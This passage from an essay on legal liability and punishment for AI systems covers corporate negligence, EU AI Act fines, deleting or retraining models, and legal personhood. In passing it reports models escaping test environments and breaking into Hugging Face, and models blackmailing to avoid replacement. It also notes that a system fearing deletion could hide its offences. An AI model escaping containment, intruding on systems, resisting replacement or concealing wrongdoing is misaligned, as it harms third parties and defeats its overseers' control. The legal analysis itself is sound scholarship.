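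- **Benefit.** The system was working for the company's benefit. Without this condition, Diamantis argues, the law would catch too many companies.
- **Negligence.** The company could have avoided the harm by taking proper care.

Weigend also repeats Diamantis's warning that if companies are criminally liable for what their employees do but not for what their machines do, they can escape liability by replacing employees with machines.

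OpenAI would probably meet the first two conditions. It built the models and could shut them down, and it ran the tests to learn what safeguards its products needed. The main dispute at any trial would be whether OpenAI was negligent. A prosecutor would point to the warnings in May, while the company could answer that it had tested the environment and that the models escaped through flaws nobody knew about. In Anthropic's case, a court would first have to decide whether Anthropic or Irregular controlled the environment. Weigend sees the same difficulty with a self-driving car, for which the designer, manufacturer, software firm, seller and corporate owner are all possible defendants. He leaves the choice to legislatures.

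Under his proposal, nobody would be convicted if a company took proper care and its robot still injured someone. That is the right result if Bhargava and Velasquez are correct, but it would not satisfy the wish for retribution that worries Danaher.

### How much the European fine could deter

The AI Act relies on fines from a regulator rather than criminal convictions. For general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, the maximum is 3% of a company's annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as Faisal (2026), in *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic*, reports. Suppose a developer has a turnover of €20 billion. Its maximum fine is €600 million. If the chance of a penalty is 10%, the expected punishment cost is

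€600 million × 0.10 = €60 million.

Even the maximum fine would therefore deter only gains below €60 million. A company of this size takes in that much in little more than a day, though turnover is not profit. Outsiders don't know how much a company saves by skipping a precaution, but the savings could be large. After the break-in, OpenAI paused some of its training to improve security and reported "significant cost and delays to frontier research".

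To deter a gain of €600 million at the same 10% chance, the fine would have to be €6 billion, or 30% of the company's turnover. A rich company might be able to pay that, so the obstacle is the legal maximum, which legislators could raise. Coffee's deterrence trap fits small developers better. The €15 million figure applies to any company with a turnover below €500 million, and a start-up that takes in €10 million a year may be unable to pay it.

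The chance of a penalty matters as much as its size. Hugging Face noticed the intruders itself and announced the break-in five days before OpenAI admitted that its models were responsible. Anthropic's three incidents became known because the company searched its own records. If regulators fine companies that search and publish the results, while those that never search go unpunished, the fines will discourage searching. If the lawyers are right that the Act exempts testing, there is no chance of a penalty under it for an escape during a test, so raising the maximum fine would not deter such escapes.

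## Whether an AI system can itself be punished

When an AI system does serious harm and no person deserves much blame for it, a court could try punishing the system. Peter Asaro considered this idea for robots in his 2011 chapter *A Body to Kick, but Still No Soul to Damn*. A robot has a body, unlike a corporation, but Asaro doubted that physical punishment would achieve anything. Beatings, prison and execution punish people because people feel pain, want to move about freely and fear death, and a robot may do none of these things. Destroying a robot that has hurt someone might still be a sensible precaution, like putting down a dog that bites, but it would not be a punishment.

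Asaro turned to corporations because courts already punish them although they aren't human. He drew on Coffee's article, particularly the idea that a penalty can change how an organisation makes decisions. But Asaro warned, in a passage Bhargava and Velasquez quote, that "a great deal of work" remained before anyone could judge how fruitful the analogy was.

### One copy or every copy

A court that wanted to punish an AI system would first have to decide what counts as the system. *The Liability Problem for Autonomous Artificial Agents* (Asaro, 2016) asks whether the offender would be one running copy of a program or, as copyright law might suggest, all the copies together. Suppose ten thousand delivery robots run the same software and one of them knocks down a pedestrian. Scrapping that robot would leave the same fault in the other 9,999 if the fault lies in the shared software. But if the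 robot picked up the fault from its own experience on one street, wiping all ten thousand would also wipe 9,999 robots that don't have it.

Chatbots and software agents are even harder to punish, because they have no particular body. A copy of a model may run for a few minutes to finish a task and then stop. By the time of a trial, only the stored model would be left to sentence, and its developer might already have replaced it. Several models took part in the Hugging Face break-in, so a prosecutor would also have had to decide whether to charge each model, each run or the whole group.

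### What the penalties would achieve

Shutdown and deletion work best as incapacitation. If a model runs only on a company's own servers, the company can switch it off and prevent it from doing more harm. But anyone who has downloaded a model can keep running it. *Punishing Artificial Intelligence* (Abbott and Sarch, 2019) adds that a program on a blockchain, a shared record kept by many computers, may be hard for anybody to deactivate. Shutdown also doesn't require a conviction, just as a regulator doesn't need one to take a car with faulty brakes off the road.

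Retraining is the closest equivalent to reform. Like Diamantis's plan for companies, it corrects the offender without requiring remorse. In Fortune (2015), the computer scientist Jerry Kaplan imagined a robot that snatches a purse. The judge orders the owner to erase the robot's memory and gives the robot to the victim for twelve months. Erasing the memory is a repair, which the owner might have wanted anyway. The year of service compensates the victim, and the owner bears the loss.

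A fine would achieve nothing, because an AI system owns nothing. This is the extreme case of Coffee's deterrence trap, because no fine can deter a system without assets even when conviction is certain:

fine × probability of conviction = $0 × 1 = $0.

Abbott and Sarch mention that legislators could require each system to have some money of its own. If the owner deposited $1 million in the system's name and the chance of conviction was 25%, the expected punishment cost would be $250,000. But the owner would lose the deposit, so the threat would deter the owner rather than the system.

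Asaro thought that threats could not deter machines, because deterrence depends on offenders recognising that their choices resemble those for which others were punished. Abbott and Sarch accept that punishment is unlikely to deter AI systems, but they argue that punishing a system could deter people. A developer who might lose a valuable system to what two other law professors call the "robot death penalty" has a reason to build it more carefully. This works only if the deletion is expensive. Deleting one copy of a program costs its developer almost nothing, and if the aim is to make the developer pay, a fine is simpler.

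Language models have weakened Asaro's objection, since they can describe a law and the penalty for breaking it. In experiments that Anthropic published in 2025, models from several developers sometimes resorted to blackmail after reading in a simulated company's emails that they were about to be replaced. The prospect of shutdown can therefore affect what a model does, but these models tried to prevent their replacement instead of behaving better. A system that wanted to avoid deletion would also have a reason to hide its offences.

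### Suffering and blame

Sparrow ruled out retribution against machines because he thought punishment requires a capacity to suffer. Bhargava and Velasquez think that suffering usually plays an important part in blame, even if causing it isn't the aim. They write that infecting a self-driving car with a virus after it killed someone would be about as productive as shooting arrows at the sky after a tornado.

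Cogley (2023), in *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots*, answers Sparrow by arguing that engineers should want military robots to respond to moral considerations and human criticism, and that they will one day be able to build such robots. In his view, if one of these robots committed a war crime, it would be blameworthy, and people would have reasons to punish it whether or not it felt pain. Cogley acknowledges that most theorists find the idea of punishing robots "utterly ludicrous", in the words of the military ethicist George Lucas.

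Cogley is right that understanding blame and feeling pain are different abilities. A person who cannot feel physical pain can still deserve prison, but prison would take away their freedom, which they care about. Unless Cogley's robot also has something it would mind losing, punishing it would amount to criticizing it and then repairing it.

Abbott and Sarch ask whether a punishment has to feel bad. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart defined it as involving pain or other consequences "normally considered unpleasant", and they emphasize the word "normally". The Norwegian mass murderer Anders Breivik wanted to go to prison because he thought it would help his political cause, yet his sentence was still a punishment. So perhaps it is enough to damage an offender's interests. The philosopher Philippa Foot held that things can be good or bad even for a plant, because it has natural functions,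 and one could extend this to an AI system. Joel Feinberg had argued earlier that only something with beliefs and desires can have interests of its own. Feinberg's view seems the better guide here, because a dishwasher also has functions but can't be punished.

If an AI system could suffer, a court could punish it in retribution, but could also treat it unjustly. Abbott and Sarch think a court need not worry about being unfair to AI systems, because they have no feelings or well-being. A system that could suffer would have a claim not to suffer for something that wasn't its fault, and it could point out that it hadn't chosen its training.

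### Whether an AI system can be guilty

Some legal scholars think courts could convict an AI system without first settling these questions. Gabriel Hallevy, the best-known defender of the idea, argued in 2010 that any "human, corporate or AI entity" that meets all the requirements of an offence can be criminally liable. Ying Hu would convict only robots that can make significant moral decisions, can communicate those decisions to people and are allowed to act without immediate human supervision. In 2019 she expected such robots to appear in the future. An AI agent that works unsupervised, refuses some requests and explains its refusals arguably meets her conditions already.

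Abbott and Sarch focus on what they call *Hard AI Crimes*, in which an AI system does something that would be a crime if a person did it, but nobody can fairly or practicably trace the act to a culpable person. Most harm involving AI does not fall into this category. If a hacker uses an AI system to rob a bank, for example, the hacker is guilty, just as someone who throws a rock is guilty of the injury it causes.

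Abbott and Sarch base their main example on Random Darknet Shopper, an art project in which a program spent $100 a week in bitcoin at an online market. It bought Ecstasy and a Hungarian passport, and in 2015 the Swiss police seized it along with its purchases. They later returned everything except the drugs. Abbott and Sarch imagine a similar program that buys course materials for new Harvard students. It learns from online discussions of engineering projects to order radioactive material, and students die. The programmers were careful, and neither they nor the university could have foreseen the purchase.

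The obvious objection to convicting the program is that it has no guilty mind. One answer is for a court to attribute a developer's intent to the program, as *respondeat superior* attributes an employee's intent to a company. But this fails in a Hard AI Crime, where no developer has a guilty mind.

Legislators could instead create offences that require no culpability. Such offences are unfair to people, but Abbott and Sarch think the unfairness matters much less for a machine. Even these offences normally require a voluntary act, so legislators would have to waive that rule or get round it by giving AI systems a legal duty to avoid certain harms. A conviction without fault would also carry less condemnation, and condemnation is one of the main reasons for wanting to convict a machine.

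One ambitious proposal for punishing AI systems is to define mental states by behaviour. Under this definition, a self-driving car would intend to hit a pedestrian if it looked for ways to make the collision more likely and adjusted its course accordingly, for instance by swerving after someone who had stepped aside. It would know a fact if it behaved as though the fact were practically certain and changed its plans when the fact turned out to be false. It would be culpable if it could take people's interests into account but gave them too little weight.

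The models that broke into Hugging Face would probably pass this test for intent, because the break-in was a means to their goal. Their culpability is less clear. A court would need evidence about whether the models could recognise Hugging Face's interests and how they weighed them, which could be slow and expensive to gather.

Abbott and Sarch defend punishing AI systems against these objections but ultimately reject it. It might deter some developers and comfort some victims, but it would require a new kind of legal person and might encourage people to treat machines as human. They prefer to make someone answerable for each system. For a commercial product, this *Responsible Person* would by default be the manufacturer or supplier. Otherwise it would be the owner, the developer or the user, in that order. A Responsible Person who negligently failed to supervise the system could face criminal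 charges.

They generally favour civil liability, though, which makes people pay for harm without convicting anyone. It would change existing law less, and they think it is proportionate to the size of the problem. When nobody is at fault, a fund could compensate the victims. The United States already does this for people injured by vaccines, using money from a tax on the vaccines.

Their conclusion depends partly on how rare Hard AI Crimes are, and in 2019 they knew of no prominent case. The break-ins of 2026 make the problem less hypothetical, but human fault may explain what happened at Hugging Face, because OpenAI missed warnings and monitors were missing. Weigend is more sceptical of the theory and argues that punishing robots criminally is at present neither coherent nor feasible.

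### The people inside a corporation

Hallevy and Hu both rely on the example of corporations. Bhargava and Velasquez object that a corporation, unlike an AI system, consists of people who can respond to its punishment. Shareholders who lose money may supervise the managers more closely, and managers at other companies may take note.

They illustrate the difference with an AI system that approves mortgages in a racist pattern because a racist programmer wrote it. If the programmer later gives up his prejudices, the system continues as before, whereas the members of a racist organisation would start to remove its racist policies if they all had the same change of heart. Punishing the mortgage system therefore can't work by changing the minds of the people who made it.

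A corporation can act only through its members, so Bhargava and Velasquez think it could nearly always plead that its members forced it to act, like someone whose brain is controlled by a neuroscientist. An AI system has no members, so it can't use this excuse, but it might still blame its developers for shaping its choices by training it.

Bhargava and Velasquez are less convincing when they say that punishing an AI system can't hurt innocent people because it isn't a group of people. It could hurt the system's owner and the people who rely on it, all of whom may be innocent. The law professor Christina Mulligan points out that taking away a unique or expensive robot could burden its owner out of proportion to the harm the robot did. Coffee would have called this overspill. Abbott and Sarch's deterrence also depends on overspill, because a developer who loses nothing when a system is deleted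 has no reason to fear the deletion.

### What victims and the public want

People may want to punish machines even if it is pointless. *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems* (Lima et al., 2020) reports two studies with 3,559 participants. On average, participants wanted to punish AI systems and robots for offences, although they didn't attribute mental states to the machines. They doubted that punishment would deter anyone or give the machines what they deserved, and they didn't want to let machines own assets, which a machine would need to pay a fine.

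Participants did think that machines could learn from their mistakes, which may explain part of the conflict if some participants understood punishment as correction. But as Lima and colleagues observe, legal punishment doesn't reprogram anything. A significant number of participants also assigned the machines no punishment at all.

Mulligan, in *Revenge Against Robots*, thinks the law should take the wish for revenge on the robot itself seriously. She argues that such revenge "may be necessary to create psychological satisfaction in those whom robots harm". Abbott and Sarch answer that satisfying a demand for revenge doesn't make the revenge just and could encourage similar demands against people.

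*Till I can get my satisfaction* (Ungless et al., 2025) also treats what would satisfy victims as an open question. In some experiments, participants punished a robot by deducting points or draining its power to train it. The public may expect something closer to human punishment. If a victim wants the offender to understand and regret the harm, deleting the program will not achieve that.

### Legal personhood

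A court can't convict something that isn't a legal person. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider "a specific legal status for robots", possibly including an "electronic personality", as one way to deal with the damage robots cause. More than 150 experts signed an open letter against the idea. The Commission has never proposed such a status.

One of the main objections to making an AI system a legal person is that it would protect people from liability. The computer scientist Joanna Bryson made this argument in 2017 with Diamantis and another co-author. Suppose a company makes its delivery robot a separate legal person and gives it €10,000. The robot then causes €5 million of damage. The victims can sue the robot, but they will recover at most €10,000, while the company keeps its profits. Companies can already limit their liability in a similar way through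 poorly funded subsidiaries, and courts sometimes make the owners pay when they abuse this arrangement. Compulsory insurance would also help, but it can cover a robot's owner without the robot being a legal person.

Abbott and Sarch note that personhood could consist only of duties, with no right to vote or own property. The judge in Kaplan's story relies on an ugly precedent for this, the American slave codes, which treated enslaved people as property while recognising that they made their own decisions. Abbott and Sarch worry more about "rights creep", in which a legal person gains rights over time. American corporations began with limited rights, and in 2010 the Supreme Court struck down limits on their independent political spending.

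Lawmakers have since moved away from the idea of making AI systems legal persons. The European Union revised its product liability rules in 2024 to cover software, including AI systems. The new rules let victims claim compensation from the manufacturer and apply to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. In the United States, Idaho in 2022 and Utah in 2024 passed laws against granting legal personhood to AI. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would do the same and leave responsibility for harm with people and companies.

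A ban on legal personhood for AI systems may not prevent it in practice. The law professor Shawn Bayern argues that some American statutes already allow a limited liability company to exist without human members. An AI system could direct such a company, which could own property, sign contracts and pay a fine.
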